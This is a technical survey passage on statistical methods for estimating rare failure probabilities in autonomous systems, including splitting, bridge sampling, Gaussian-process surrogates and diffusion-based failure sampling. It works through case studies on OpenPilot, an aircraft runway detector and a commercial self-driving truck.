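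Each run put OpenPilot's car and five others on about a kilometre of motorway for up to ten seconds. A run had 426 parameters. Four described the weather, and 18 set the cars' starting positions and speeds. The other 404 were weights in the last layer of a neural network trained to imitate human drivers. This network drove all five other cars, so they shared a driving style within each run.

Norden and colleagues measured safety by the shortest time to collision during each run. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to touch if both kept their current velocities. A run counted as a failure if this time fell below 0.1 seconds, so failures included near misses as well as collisions. About one run in 10,000 failed. Each run covered roughly 200 metres, so this is about one failure per 1,250 miles.

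They compared splitting with direct sampling at the same number of simulations, starting each of seven trials with 450 runs. Splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten for failures, but direct sampling was better for events with a probability above one in a thousand. The formula predicts a factor of about 70 for failures if the draws are independent and a tenth of the runs survive each round, so similar copies and extra steps probably reduced the gain considerably.

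Combining splitting with importance sampling gave a larger saving. Norden and colleagues trained a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, on the failures that splitting had found, then used it as the proposal for importance sampling. The resulting estimates had a hundredth of the variance of direct sampling, even when direct sampling was given extra runs to match the computation used for splitting. However, a proposal trained this way can easily leave out any kind of failure that splitting missed. The check against direct sampling used about 160,000 runs, which would contain only about 16 failures at this failure rate.

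### Sun, rain and the planner

The failures fell into four groups, divided by weather (direct sunlight or rain) and by whether the cars were moving at similar or very different speeds. Collisions were glancing when the speeds were similar and violent when they were very different. OpenPilot misjudged the lane boundaries in rain, while in sunlight it failed to detect the car ahead and drove into it.

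Norden and colleagues traced one of the sunlight crashes through the software. After the sun blinded the camera, the vision system correctly reported that it was very uncertain where the car ahead was, but its best estimate of that car's position also moved forward. The planning software relied on the estimate, made too little allowance for the uncertainty, and accelerated. Each component could have passed a test on its own, which is a good argument for testing the complete system.

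The crash rate is much harder to interpret. It is nearly 400 times the rate for American drivers on highways, who crash once every 479,000 miles, but it includes near misses, and no human driver could take over in the simulation. The simulator did not model radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used to help detect other vehicles. Norden and colleagues also left out the system that disengages OpenPilot when the driver stops watching the road.

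The weather was also unusual, with rain in 42 per cent of the runs under the formulas in the paper's appendix. If the true figure were 10 per cent, the rain crashes would contribute only about a quarter as much to the total. The study is therefore better evidence about how OpenPilot can crash than about how often it crashed on real roads. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly criticises some studies in the field for reporting failure rates without evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

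### Replacing the hard levels with a slope

A hard level treats all the runs that pass it alike and gives no direction for improving them. Two of the OpenPilot researchers helped develop a method that does. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) replace each level with a smooth penalty:

$$\rho_k(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})\, e^{-\beta_k \max(0,\; g(\mathbf{x}) - \gamma)} .$$

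Failures keep their full likelihood, and other runs lose more of it the further they are from failing. With $\beta = 1$, a run two units short of failure keeps 14 per cent of its likelihood, and with $\beta = 3$ it keeps 0.25 per cent. The algorithm raises $\beta$ from zero in stages, so the distribution approaches the failure distribution.

Because the penalty is smooth, the Markov chain can use its slope. The algorithm moves each run like a ball rolling over a landscape where dangerous and likely runs lie low. This requires the gradient of the safety measure, which is how much the measure changes with each parameter. If the simulator cannot provide the gradient, the tester can take it from a surrogate.

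The runs no longer pass or fail a level, so the algorithm cannot count survivors. It has to estimate how much total likelihood remains from one stage to the next, and does this by bridge sampling. If $Z_k$ is the total likelihood at stage $k$,

$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\big[\sqrt{\rho_k / \rho_{k-1}}\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1} / \rho_k}\,\big]},$$

where the top average is over runs from stage $k-1$ and the bottom one over runs from stage $k$. Multiplying these ratios together, and then by the share of failures in the final stage, gives the failure probability. The estimate is accurate only if neighbouring stages overlap. Sinha and colleagues therefore use normalizing flows to warp each stage towards the same standard normal distribution, which increases the overlap and makes the landscape easier to move through.

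They compared the methods over ten trials, with the same budget of between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations for each method on a given problem. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical relative errors:

| System | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Splitting | Bridge sampling | Bridge sampling with warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
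| Car climbing out of a valley | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing program 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing program 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The full method had the smallest error on every system. Without warping, it beat splitting on only four of the six, so the smooth penalty alone was not a reliable improvement. Each racing simulation took up to a minute, so Sinha and colleagues could run only 2 million direct simulations to establish the true rates. At the lower rate, about 19 of those would end in failure. The racing errors are therefore less certain than the rest and leave out any bias.

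The racing programs also show why failure rates are worth estimating. Their average scores were almost identical, at 903 and 899, yet the program with the higher average had disastrous scores about two and a half times as often. The car in the valley shows the limits of formal proofs. Other researchers had formally verified its neural network controller, but only for a range of starting positions with the car at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, it failed about once in 60,000 runs.

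### When the levels lead the wrong way

Splitting did worse than direct sampling on the car in the valley. The failures occupied a thin, sharply curved region of starting positions and speeds. Most random changes to a run there take it outside the region, so the Markov chain rejects them and the copies hardly change. After a few levels, a large set of runs may all come from a few of the original ones.

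Splitting can also fail when the safety measure does not change as a failure approaches. Suppose a second disturbance, $Y$, independent of $X$ and with the same distribution, also causes a failure above 4 but does not affect the safety measure below that. The failure probability doubles to $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. The first 3,800 runs have only about a one in nine chance of including a failure due to $Y$. If they include none, the algorithm selects runs with high values of $X$ and will usually report about half the true probability, as importance sampling did in the two-tailed example. Splitting would avoid this mistake if $X$ alone caused failures in both directions and the measure tracked both, because about 190 runs on each side would survive the first round.

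Time to collision can miss danger in this way. Two cars side by side at the same speed in neighbouring lanes have an infinite time to collision until one starts to turn. The algorithm may therefore discard a run in which a driver is about to swerve, because it looks safer than a routine approach to a slower car. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that splitting finds different kinds of failure depending on the number of runs and how freely the Markov chain moves. If a kind of crash gives an early sign in only one run in a thousand, the 450 initial runs would probably not include that sign.

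Breitung published a set of counterexamples to subset simulation in 2019. In one recent response, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines levels with several importance sampling proposals. The algorithm selects the best runs from each proposal separately before setting the common level, so runs from one promising region cannot immediately displace those from the others. It then assigns each run to the proposal most likely to have produced it and refits the proposals by the cross-entropy method.

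On a test function with four separate failure regions and a failure probability of $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, the method found all four regions using four proposals. A rival method with the same number of proposals found two. With 50 draws per proposal, or 200 per round, the method had a relative error of 16 per cent. An earlier form of subset simulation that uses a single proposal instead of a Markov chain had an error of 21 per cent with the same number of draws, so the advantage was modest. On another function with three failure regions, the method's error was 16 per cent and the earlier form's was 73 per cent.

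Helal and Elvira did not compare their algorithm with standard subset simulation, and all their tests used mathematical functions rather than simulated machines. The tester also has to choose the number of proposals without knowing how many failure regions exist. When they used only two proposals on the four-region problem, the error stayed above 30 per cent for every number of draws they tried.

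Estimation also becomes harder when there are many parameters. On a simple function of 80 variables, the single-proposal method estimated a failure probability of $5.6 \times 10^{-12}$; the true value was $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$. Helal and Elvira's algorithm came within about 10 per cent of the true value. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests, said they already use techniques such as subset simulation, and they named scenarios with many parameters as a key limitation.

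### Restarting a run partway

López and Azarbahram avoid the Markov chain by using a method closer to Kahn and Harris's particles. When a run reaches a level, their program saves the simulator's state, then restarts it several times with new random events. This works only if the simulator can resume from a saved state and chance still affects what happens next. It would not have helped with OpenPilot, because the 426 parameters were fixed at the start and the simulation was deterministic after that, so a copy restarted halfway through would have repeated the original run.

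Their application was a wireless network that fails if its delay stays above 100 milliseconds for five seconds. Delay alone would be a poor safety measure, since a large but brief delay is harmless. They instead used

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{delay}}{100 \text{ ms}},\, 1\right) + \frac{\text{time above the limit}}{5 \text{ s}},$$

which rises from 0 to 2. Once the delay has passed its limit, only the time without recovery raises the measure further. López and Azarbahram say that a safety measure should rise on average as failure approaches, though it need not rise throughout every run.

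Their budget was enough for 4,167 complete one-minute simulations, so direct sampling could not resolve probabilities below about one in 4,200. They calculate that four levels with at least 100 attempts each could reach one in 100 million. The program normally stops a level after 20 successes, which saves effort but biases the estimate upwards, by up to 5 per cent per level and about 20 per cent over all four. If no run reaches the next level before the budget runs out, the program returns a failure probability of zero. That zero is best read as an unfinished calculation, because a few hundred more attempts might have reached the next level.

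## A runway detector for aircraft: estimating failure probability from few simulations

Importance sampling and splitting reduce the number of simulations, but most of the driving tests still took thousands. If each simulation is slow or expensive, a tester can use a surrogate, such as the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation, to predict most of the results. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate and 999 simulations to estimate how often a neural network would fail to find the runway as an aircraft came in to land. The company Xwing funded the research, and the results were meant to supplement the FAA's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

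The network takes an image from a forward-facing camera and predicts the corners of the runway and a box around it. The flight simulator X-Plane supplied the images. Moss and colleagues counted a failure whenever the network missed the runway. They did not search over pixels, but varied two inputs from which the simulator drew each image:

| Input | Range | Disturbance model |
|---|---|---|
| Glide slope (angle of descent) | 1 to 7 degrees | Normal, with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5 |
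| Distance to the runway | 0.1 to 4 nautical miles | Upper half of a normal distribution centred on 0, with standard deviation 1 |

### Predicting the untested approaches

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown outcomes at all inputs as normally distributed variables that are correlated with each other. The correlation is high for neighbouring inputs and fades with distance. Moss and colleagues used the covariance

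$$k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') = s^2 e^{-|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'|/\ell},$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation fades. Given the results $\mathbf{z}$ of the tests so far, the prediction at a new input has

$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1} \mathbf{z}, \qquad \text{variance} = s^2 - \mathbf{k}^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1} \mathbf{k},$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ holds the covariances between the tests and $\mathbf{k}$ those between the tests and the new input. A pass or a fail is not a normally distributed number, so the method converts each result to log-odds first and converts the predictions back to probabilities afterwards.

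Suppose that glide slope is the only input, $s$ and $\ell$ are both 1, and the tester has run two tests. The network found the runway at 3 degrees and missed it at 5. If a pass counts as a 1 per cent chance of failure and a miss as 99 per cent, the surrogate predicts:

| Glide slope | Predicted chance of a miss | Uncertainty, as a share of its value before any tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 35% | 99% |
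| 3 degrees (tested) | 1% | 0% |
| 3.5 degrees | 12% | 78% |
| 4 degrees | 50% | 87% |
| 5 degrees (tested) | 99% | 0% |
| 7 degrees | 65% | 99% |

The 35 per cent estimate at 1 degree is little more than a guess. The nearest test is 2 degrees away, so the prediction has moved most of the way back to 50 per cent.

### Choosing the next test

A test is most informative when its result is hard to predict. In information theory, a result with a 50 per cent chance of failure carries one bit of information on average, and one with a 12 per cent chance carries about half a bit. Some methods calculate how much each possible test should reduce the uncertainty about the failure region. Moss and colleagues use simpler scores. Write $\pi(\mathbf{x})$ for the predicted chance of failure, $\sigma(\mathbf{x})$ for the uncertainty and $t$ for the number of the round. Each round chooses three tests:

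1. To explore, it takes the input with the highest $\sigma(\mathbf{x})\, p(\mathbf{x})^{1/(\alpha t)}$.
2. To refine the boundary between passes and failures, it takes the input with the highest $\big[\pi(\mathbf{x})(1 - \pi(\mathbf{x})) + 0.1\,\sigma(\mathbf{x})\big]\, p(\mathbf{x})^{1/(\alpha t)}$. The product $\pi(1-\pi)$ peaks where $\pi$ is a half.
3. To sample likely failures, it draws an input at random from the disturbance model, restricted to inputs where $\pi(\mathbf{x}) + 0.1\,\sigma(\mathbf{x})$ is at least 0.5.

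The exponent $1/(\alpha t)$ makes the search favour likely approaches at first and widen later. With $\alpha = 1$, an approach that is a thousand times less likely than another gets a thousandth of the other's weight in the first round, half in the tenth and 93 per cent in the hundredth.

After the three tests, the method refits the surrogate and begins the next round. At the end it applies the surrogate to a grid of 500 by 500 inputs and adds up the likelihood of those it predicts to fail:

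$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(\mathbf{x}_i)\, \mathbb{1}\{\pi(\mathbf{x}_i) \ge 0.5\}}{\sum_i p(\mathbf{x}_i)} .$$

This is importance sampling with the grid as the proposal, and it costs almost nothing because the surrogate replaces the simulator.

One run of the procedure therefore serves all three validation tasks. Any failed test solves the falsification problem, and the failed test with the highest $p(\mathbf{x})$ is the most likely failure found. Both results come from real simulations, so a poor surrogate can make the search inefficient but cannot produce a false failure. It can, however, make the estimated failure probability wrong, because that estimate is computed from the surrogate.

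The grid formula also assumes that the same input always gives the same result. For systems with random outcomes, Moss and colleagues weight the observed results instead. They tried this on a simulated navigation problem where about one run in 2,400 fails, but about 9 per cent of their tests failed.

### The estimate for the runway detector

The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 tests, and the failures formed several separate regions. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.0058, or one in 172, after just over 400 tests. Direct sampling would have found about six failures in 999 runs, which gives a relative error of about 40 per cent. Reducing that error to 10 per cent would take about 17,000 runs.

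The most likely failure had a density of 0.02, compared with about 0.64 for a 3-degree approach close to the runway, so the detector seems to handle the most ordinary approaches. But 0.0058 is the chance of missing the runway at one position drawn from the disturbance model, and a landing system would process many images during each descent. If the misses cluster at certain distances, the chance of at least one miss during a landing could be much higher.

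The estimate also depends on the assumed spread of glide slopes, which Moss and colleagues did not fit to flight data. If failures began 1.5 degrees either side of the mean, 0.27 per cent of approaches would be that far out with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, but 1.2 per cent with 0.6 degrees. As with importance weights, correcting the distribution would not require new simulations.

### Functions with known answers

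Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so Moss and colleagues measured accuracy on three mathematical functions of two inputs. They fitted the same surrogate to 999 tests each time and changed only how they chose the tests. The table gives the relative error in the failure probability:

| How the tests were chosen | One region, modelled on the runway detector's | Two square regions | Three smooth regions |
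|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube (random but evenly spread) | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence (evenly spread) | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Regular grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Bayesian safety validation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

On the first function, the surrogate fitted to uniformly random tests classified 99.2 per cent of the input space correctly, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 26 per cent, presumably because it misclassified some likely inputs. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the estimate. Direct sampling produced no estimate for this function from 252,500 runs.

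Moss and colleagues also switched the three rules on and off, using the function with two square regions and only 90 tests. Refining the boundary alone gave an error of 94 per cent in the estimated failure probability, because without exploration the search can use all its tests around one region. Sampling likely failures alone gave an error of 22 per cent. Exploration alone gave 4.4 per cent, close to the 3.6 per cent for all three rules together, so exploration seems to account for most of the estimate's accuracy. The other rules help more with finding failures. With all three, 30 per cent of the tests failed, compared with 4 per cent under exploration alone, and the most likely failure found was eight times as likely as the one exploration found alone.

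### Failures the surrogate does not know about

The main objection to this method is that the surrogate's errors directly affect the estimate. The formula counts every input with a predicted chance of failure below 50 per cent as safe, however uncertain the prediction. In the example with two tests, it would count a glide slope of 1 degree as safe.

A small untested region can contain most of the failure probability. Suppose the detector also misses the runway whenever the glide slope is between 2.9 and 3.1 degrees and the distance is between 1.0 and 1.2 nautical miles. This patch covers 0.17 per cent of the input space, but it has a probability of 0.014, more than twice the published estimate. A search that favours likely inputs would probably place a test there. If it did not, the surrogate would predict that the patch is safe because the tests around it succeeded, and the estimate would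 not reveal the error.

The true probability is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \hat{P}_{\text{fail}} + P(\text{fails but predicted safe}) - P(\text{safe but predicted to fail}).$$

A tester can estimate the two corrections by drawing fresh inputs from the disturbance model and simulating them. Three hundred draws would have a 98 per cent chance of hitting the invented patch at least once. Small errors are harder to rule out. By the rule used for clean miles, the tester would need about 5,200 draws without a missed failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that missed failures add no more than a tenth to the estimate. That is a third of the draws direct sampling would need for similar accuracy, so much of the surrogate's saving in simulations depends on trusting it without this check.

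The method is still useful. The network's developers can use the hundreds of real failures, mapped by angle and distance, to see what to fix, and a large error is unlikely to go unnoticed when the failure boundary is smooth and the space has only two dimensions. But the method is a weaker basis for a certified failure rate.

### Why two inputs

Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll angle, time of day, weather and different airports as inputs. Each extra input spreads the tests more thinly. With two inputs, 999 tests are equivalent to a grid with about 32 values of each, but with six inputs the grid has only about three values of each. Most untested inputs would then be too far from any test for the Gaussian process to provide much information about them.

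The computation also grows. The time to fit a Gaussian process rises with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests multiplies it by about eight. Two more inputs would expand the final grid from 250,000 points to 62.5 billion, so Moss and colleagues recommend adaptive importance sampling instead of a grid.

### A second surrogate near the boundary

Researchers in structural and aerospace reliability have worked on both the surrogate's errors and the number of inputs. In *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) fit a simple polynomial to the whole input space, then mark a buffer zone where its prediction is close to the failure threshold. They run more simulations in that zone and fit a second polynomial to replace the first one there.

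They tested this on a simulation of gas chemistry around a spacecraft entering the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon. It had four uncertain inputs, and a failure was an unusually high value of a quantity related to radiated heat. The simulation was cheap enough to run 10 million times, which gave a reference answer:

| Failure probability | Error with 70 simulations and one surrogate | Error with 56 more simulations and a local surrogate |
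|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 49.5% | 0.2% |

At the lower probability, none of the first 70 simulations produced a failure. The simulator returned a smoothly varying number, so the surrogate could still indicate roughly where the failure region was. It could not have done this from 70 passes by the runway detector.

The buffer zone has to contain the true boundary. In a one-dimensional example, a zone that was too narrow left an error of 1.6 per cent, and doubling its threshold removed the error. The method also assumes that all inputs are uniformly distributed and that there is only one buffer zone, so it would need changes to handle the runway detector's several failure regions.

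### Fewer directions

A system with many inputs may respond to only a few combinations of them. One test problem in Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method*, has 100 independent standard normal inputs and fails when

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i > 4 + \frac{5}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

Only the sum and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ matter. A surrogate that knew this would have a two-dimensional problem.

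The active subspace method finds such combinations from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input. It averages the products of the gradient's components over many inputs and finds the directions in which the output changes most. Many simulators do not provide gradients, so Breaz and colleagues take them from a Gaussian process. They rotate the inputs to line up with these directions, refit the Gaussian process to the same simulations, and repeat. They then use the directions to build a proposal for importance sampling.

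On this problem, whose failure probability is $6.62 \times 10^{-6}$, the method needed 978 simulations on average and had a typical error of 18 per cent. Sequential importance sampling, which uses no surrogate, needed 24,000 and had an error of 34 per cent. An older method, which finds the most likely failure and then samples around it, needed 2,702 simulations but had an error of 9 per cent, so the new method was not clearly better than the older one here.

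For a steel plate with 869 inputs, the method used 3,281 simulations, compared with 14,000 for sequential importance sampling. The two estimates were similar, at $3.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $4.4 \times 10^{-8}$, but earlier researchers had reported a probability more than a hundred times higher for what should have been the same plate. Breaz and colleagues suspect a subtle difference in the simulators. If so, that difference affected the estimate far more than the choice of sampling method did.

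Breaz and colleagues acknowledge that, after reducing the dimensions, their search hardly explores the directions it discards, and that it may underestimate the probability of failure when there are several separate kinds of failure.

### Real simulations for the final estimate

Breaz and colleagues use the surrogate only to decide where to sample, and calculate the probability from real simulations. They tested their method on a truss, a framework of 23 bars, with ten uncertain inputs. It needed 1,760 simulations, and its estimates averaged within 1 per cent of the true value. A rival method that calculated the probability from its surrogate needed only 350 simulations, but its estimates averaged 27 per cent too low.

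In *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, Gao and Karniadakis (2026) also allow real simulations in the final step, on problems with up to 100 inputs. Their surrogate is a neural network that compresses the inputs into a few numbers. An ordinary neural network gives no reliable measure of its own uncertainty, so they choose tests that lie close to the predicted failure boundary and whose compressed numbers differ from those of earlier tests. They refine the surrogate only where the current proposal draws its samples.

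These methods usually use one set of simulations to build the surrogate and another to estimate the probability. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) use every simulation for both, and aim to need hundreds of simulations rather than thousands. They warn that an earlier method based on Gaussian processes can miss an isolated failure region if its first tests are too alike. Their proposal distribution therefore always includes the disturbance model as one component, and they prove that the estimate converges to the true probability as the number of tests grows.

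That proof applies only in the long run. If a tenth of 300 tests were drawn from the disturbance model, those 30 would have only a 3 per cent chance of hitting a separate failure region whose probability is one in a thousand. The other 270 might find it if the surrogate is still uncertain there, but so few tests can't guarantee it.

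## A commercial driving system: sampling the whole range of failures

Engineers cannot tell from an estimated failure probability what to repair, and a single counterexample usually leads to a single repair. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on one kind of failure. Engineers can learn more by sampling from the failure distribution, which is the disturbance model restricted to runs that fail, because each kind of failure then appears roughly in proportion to its likelihood.

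These proportions matter because they let engineers estimate how much a repair would reduce the failure probability. Suppose the braking car's engineers draw a hundred crashes from its failure distribution and replay them with the repaired rule, which lets the car brake after two detections in any three looks. About 77 would end safely, which matches the fall in failure probability calculated earlier. This takes only a hundred simulations, and the engineers don't have to estimate the failure probability again. If a repair might cause new failures, they would have to draw a new sample to find them.

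### The truck and its sensors

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in a commercial driving system for trucks. Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, supported the research and employs three of the authors. The driving system generates long paths, chooses among them by a hierarchy of rules, and adjusts the chosen path for safety and comfort. It also has safety overrides and separate modes for departure, motorway and arrival. Warner and colleagues treated the system as a black box and connected it to Object Sim, a commercial simulator. In their test scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a motorway.

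The disturbances were errors in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. Each error came from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that grew with distance:

$$\sigma_x = 1 + 0.02x, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.2 + 0.00625y,$$

where $x$ is the distance along the road and $y$ the distance across it. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres.

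Warner and colleagues chose the error distribution as an upper limit and did not measure it on a real sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensors stay within this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This does not quite follow, because the model draws an independent error at every time step, whereas a real sensor's errors can persist. If the truck averages ten successive measurements, independent errors of 2 metres shrink to about 0.6 metres, but a persistent error stays at 2 metres. A badly aligned sensor could therefore be more dangerous than the simulated one even if its individual errors were no larger.

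### Training a model to produce failures

Warner and colleagues compared direct sampling with two search methods. One was adaptive stress testing, in which an agent learns disturbances that lead to likely failures. The other was diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*.

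A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random numbers into new examples resembling its training data. Many image generators work this way. During training, a program takes an example $\mathbf{x}_0$ and repeatedly shrinks it slightly and adds random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, until almost nothing of the example remains:

$$\mathbf{x}_k = \sqrt{1 - b_k}\;\mathbf{x}_{k-1} + \sqrt{b_k}\;\boldsymbol{\epsilon}.$$

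The fixed numbers $b_k$ set how much noise each step adds. The network learns to reverse these steps, so it can turn pure noise into a new example. In DiFS, each example is a complete disturbance trajectory. The network also takes a robustness value as input, so the tester can specify how close to failure the disturbances should bring the system.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw disturbance trajectories from the disturbance model, simulate them, and train the network on the trajectories and their robustness values.
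2. Set a level so that a fixed share of the trajectories, such as the worst 30 or 50 per cent, lies below it.
3. Generate new trajectories from the network, asking for robustness values spread evenly between the current level and failure.
4. Simulate the new trajectories, store them with the robustness they actually had, and lower the level to match the worst of them.
5. Retrain the network on the most dangerous stored trajectories and return to the third step, until the level reaches failure.

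The falling levels resemble those of multilevel splitting, but the network replaces the Markov chain that varies the surviving runs. The robustness input makes near failures useful for training, and on a simple two-dimensional problem it cut the number of rounds from eight to four.

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five systems with up to 1,200 disturbance values per run. They used 50,000 or 100,000 simulations for each system. One system was a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. After training, more than 66 per cent of the runs that DiFS generated were failures, even for the lander and an F-16's ground collision avoidance system.

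These steps do not guarantee that failures appear in the right proportions. The cross-entropy method weights its samples by their likelihood under the disturbance model, but DiFS retrains on its own output without weights. Suppose a pendulum falls left and right equally often, but the network happens to produce 60 left falls for every 40 right ones. The next round trains on that mixture and no step corrects the imbalance, so the tester has to check the proportions by experiment.

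### Collisions on the motorway

After training each method on 1,000 runs, Warner and colleagues evaluated what it had learned:

| Method | Evaluation runs | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-likelihood of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

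The truck's software was much more robust than a standard car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, which failed in 40 per cent of direct simulations. But 2,000 runs without a collision rule out only failure rates above 0.15 per cent, so the truck's collisions may not be especially rare under this noise. Warner and colleagues describe both searches as importance sampling in their title, but they did not use importance weights to estimate a crash rate.

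Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure, yet its collisions were far less likely than those from DiFS. The difference of about 1,380 in log-likelihood is a factor of about $10^{599}$. The exact factor means little because the runs differ in length, but the direction seems clear. The agent had learned to cause a collision almost every time, but not to do so with ordinary errors. The results also depended heavily on the method's settings. In preliminary trials, reducing the penalty for a safe run from 10,000 to 1,000 raised the average log-likelihood from −5,360 to −2,124 and lowered the collision rate from 96 to 72 per cent.

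DiFS had only two rounds of training, with 500 runs each, because the simulator limited the total running time. This may explain why so few of its runs failed compared with Delecki and colleagues' tests. The 300 evaluation runs contained nine collisions and ten near misses. Warner and colleagues classed five of the collisions as planning failures and four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. But a better planner might have braked in time to avoid those four. On average, the required braking passed the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, while the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds about two seconds earlier.

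Warner and colleagues conclude that DiFS finds more diverse failures than adaptive stress testing, which tends to repeat one pattern. This is plausible given how the methods work, but the paper includes no diversity score, and nine collisions are too few to show a wide range of failures.

### Patterns in the errors

To find out what the failures had in common, Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 300 failures from adaptive stress testing. This technique treats each failure as a long list of errors and finds the directions in which the lists vary most. An analyst can then approximate each failure by its position along a few of those directions. Warner and colleagues used these positions to sort the failures into three clusters, and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors. When they replayed these sequences, the truck collided in every scenario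 they tried.

The sequences also included errors that contributed nothing to the crash. A collision required errors to the left, but the agent first added errors to the right, which made the run less likely. The largest components tended to occur just before impact, so engineers could use them to decide which part of the encounter to examine.

The three clusters are weaker evidence of three kinds of failure, because the clustering algorithm, K-means, always divides the data into as many groups as the analyst requests. The first three components also explained only about 40 per cent of the variation in errors along the road, so the typical sequences leave out much of how the failures differed.

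### Working backwards from the crash

For small problems, it is possible to sample the failure distribution exactly. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, start by calculating $v(s)$, the probability of eventually failing from each state $s$. It is 1 for a failure and 0 for a run that has ended safely. For every other state, it is the average over the states that could come next:

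$$v(s) = \sum_{x} p(x \mid s)\, v(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that disturbance $x$ leads to. Dynamic programming solves this by working backwards from the final states. The tester then draws each disturbance with probability

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)} .$$

For the braking car, this formula gives the state-dependent proposal described earlier. The crash probability after a miss at the first look is 0.0280, so the simulated camera misses at that look with probability 0.1 × 0.0280 / 0.0126, or 0.22. Crashes are then sampled exactly in proportion to their likelihood, provided that the current state contains everything that affects the future and the disturbances are the only source of randomness.

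Corso and colleagues tested a simulated car turning left at a T-junction. They divided position and speed into 15 values each, which gave 900 possible states per car when combined with lane and turn signal. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, but five have about 590 trillion. They therefore split the five-car problem into four, each containing the car under test and one other. A neural network then combined the four failure probabilities, using simulations of all five cars to learn which pair mattered in each situation.

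| Scene | Direct sampling | Cross-entropy method | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 0.8% of runs failed | 0.9% | 16.7% |
| Five cars | 0.11% | 0.27% | 22.2% |

An exact sampler would produce a collision every time from any start where one is possible. The shortfall probably comes from rounding positions and speeds to the grid, and from starts that cannot lead to a collision. The failures were also less likely than those found by direct sampling, which produces failures in the right proportions by construction. The difference may arise partly because the method pushes every start towards a crash, including those where a crash requires unusual driving.

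Splitting the scene also kept the search from finding crashes that required two drivers to do something unusual at the same moment. Each of the four other drivers had seven possible disturbances, which gave 2,401 combinations at every step. Corso and colleagues reduced these to 28 by letting only one driver deviate at a time. The search could still find a driver who signalled a turn and then went straight on, which led the car under test to pull out.

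### Tilting a learned distribution

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* also uses a diffusion model, but trains it once and then steers it. The model learns the joint distribution $p(z)$ of inputs and the runs they produce. A second network learns a score $S(z)$, which is higher for runs closer to failure. Exponential tilting multiplies the distribution by a factor that grows with the score:

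$$p_\beta(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\beta S(z)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Of all the distributions with the same average score, this one is closest to the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, DiffTilt nudges each denoising step towards higher scores, picks one of the resulting candidates and simulates its input. It then retrains the score on the result.

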